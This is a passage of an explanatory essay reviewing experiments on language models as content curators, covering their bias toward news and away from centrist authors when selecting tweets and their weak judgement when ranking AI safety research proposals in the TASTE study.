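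The models still preferred news. Under the neutral instruction, its share was 27.6 percentage points higher among the tweets they chose than among those they passed over. They also favoured tweets that were longer, more negative and more opinionated. R², this time adjusted for the unequal groups, averaged 0.044 for topic, 0.029 for length and 0.014 for how positive or negative a tweet was.

Part of this may be a preference for tweets that make sense on their own. More than half of the tweets mentioned another user, and the models tended to avoid those. A curator who can't see what Sam wrote can't tell what "@sam exactly, told you so" is about. The average tweet had only 92 characters, so longer tweets also gave the models more to judge.

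Authors on the left wrote a larger share of the tweets the models chose than of the tweets they rejected, by 3.8 percentage points. The share was also 2.6 points larger for authors on the right, but 4.9 points smaller for centrists. Centrists made up 31% of the authors, so if they posted as often as everyone else, they would have written about 27 of every 100 chosen tweets and 32 of every 100 rejected ones. The gap for centrists was below 3 points when the models selected for popular or engaging tweets, and close to 8 when they selected for controversial or informative ones.

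This is more direct evidence of a tilt away from the political centre than the polarisation score was, but it concerns authors' views rather than the content of their tweets, and people with strong views can still tweet about non-political subjects. People further from the centre may also write more about news. When the researchers adjusted for topic, length and other features of the text, the advantage for right-leaning authors was no longer significant for any model, while the disadvantage for centrists remained for two of the three. Something else in the centrists' tweets seems to have made those two models less likely to choose them, but the study can't identify it.

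R² for an author's ideology was only 0.004, so the effect is weak for any one tweet. Repeated across millions of selections, it could still make moderate people noticeably less visible on a platform.

### More information, but not more context

If models choose badly because they see only the text, showing them more might help. Pagan and colleagues tested this by adding facts about the account, such as its number of followers, in one version, likes and retweets in another, and both in a third. In a final version, they also gave the models survey answers from the people who wrote the posts, including their age, race and ideology.

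The models used popularity figures when they could see them. Compared with when the figures were hidden, R² for likes rose from 0.003 to 0.023, and the chosen tweets' average number of likes rose from 2.8 to 7.8. Their authors' average following doubled from about 57,000 to 116,000. A few huge accounts dominate these averages, since the typical author had 133 followers and the typical tweet had no likes.

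The extra information didn't weaken the preference for news. It made the models somewhat less sensitive to toxicity and tone, but the gaps between groups of authors mostly grew. The loss for centrists grew from about 5 points to 9 by the final version. The survey answers made little difference once the models had the popularity figures, so likes and followers probably account for most of the change.

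The result makes sense if we separate context from engagement signals. A like count shows what other people did, so a model that relies on it is choosing posts the way an editor chooses stories by traffic. It doesn't show whether the author has been wrong before or whether the claim is old news. Neither experiment gave the models that kind of information, so the failure of likes and follower counts isn't evidence against giving a model context.

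Another remedy is to have the model describe posts and let someone else set the priorities. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this approach on X with value sliders, using a language model to label each post. The "Novelty" slider covers excitement, stimulation and change, and users who want less of these can turn it down. The model can still mislabel a post, but it no longer has to guess what "relevant" means.

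By December 2026, all the models in both experiments were more than a year old. GPT-4o Mini and the two Gemini models were also small and cheap, though a platform might well use cheap models to read millions of posts. The preference for news appeared in models from three companies, which suggests that it isn't specific to one company's models. But newer models may respond to the same instruction differently, so the preference may not have lasted.

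### Picking the better research proposal

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave newer models a harder test of selection, on a subject where expertise should matter. The models had to choose between proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. As with the journalists and TEDx volunteers, the question is whether a curator can recognise good work before anyone knows how it will turn out.

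Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The experts found this difficult too. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. About 17% of their disagreements arose because one of them had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time.

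The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst matched them 41% of the time. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points, so most of the models may have done no better than chance. Newer models didn't clearly do better. The oldest of the 19, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 56%, and the newest, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%.

Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated confidence by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points.

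An earlier test, *TastyBench*, found that models were also poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. Its creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research, which fits the weak link between citations and replication.

A curator can have poor judgement without favouring novelty, since one who guesses will pick new and old ideas equally often. To test directly whether models favour novelty, Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (more likely to be finished by a team of two) and which was newer compared with existing research. They then correlated these ratings with the models' own choices and with the researchers' choices.

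| Models' rating of | Correlation with the model's own choice | Correlation with the researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | +0.56 to +0.83 | +0.07 to +0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to +0.12 | +0.36 to +0.51 |

The models chose the proposals they rated as more important and gave almost no weight to novelty, whereas the expert researchers preferred newer ideas. The models could evidently recognise novelty, because their novelty ratings tracked the researchers' choices better than their importance ratings did. A model would probably have matched those choices more often if it had simply picked the proposal it rated as newer.

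This is the opposite of what we would expect if weak judgement pushed a curator towards whatever seems new. It may be related to the preference for news, since in both cases the models appear to choose what sounds important. That is a guess based on two very different tasks, and neither of the experiments with social media posts measured novelty.

The proposals also differ from what a curator normally sees. One model had written them all, and an earlier filter had removed the weakest, so none was competing for attention the way a post or press release does. A preference for startling claims might appear only when the options include some.

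A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. A model that could look up earlier papers might find that a promising idea had already failed twice, which it couldn't learn by thinking longer about the proposal itself.
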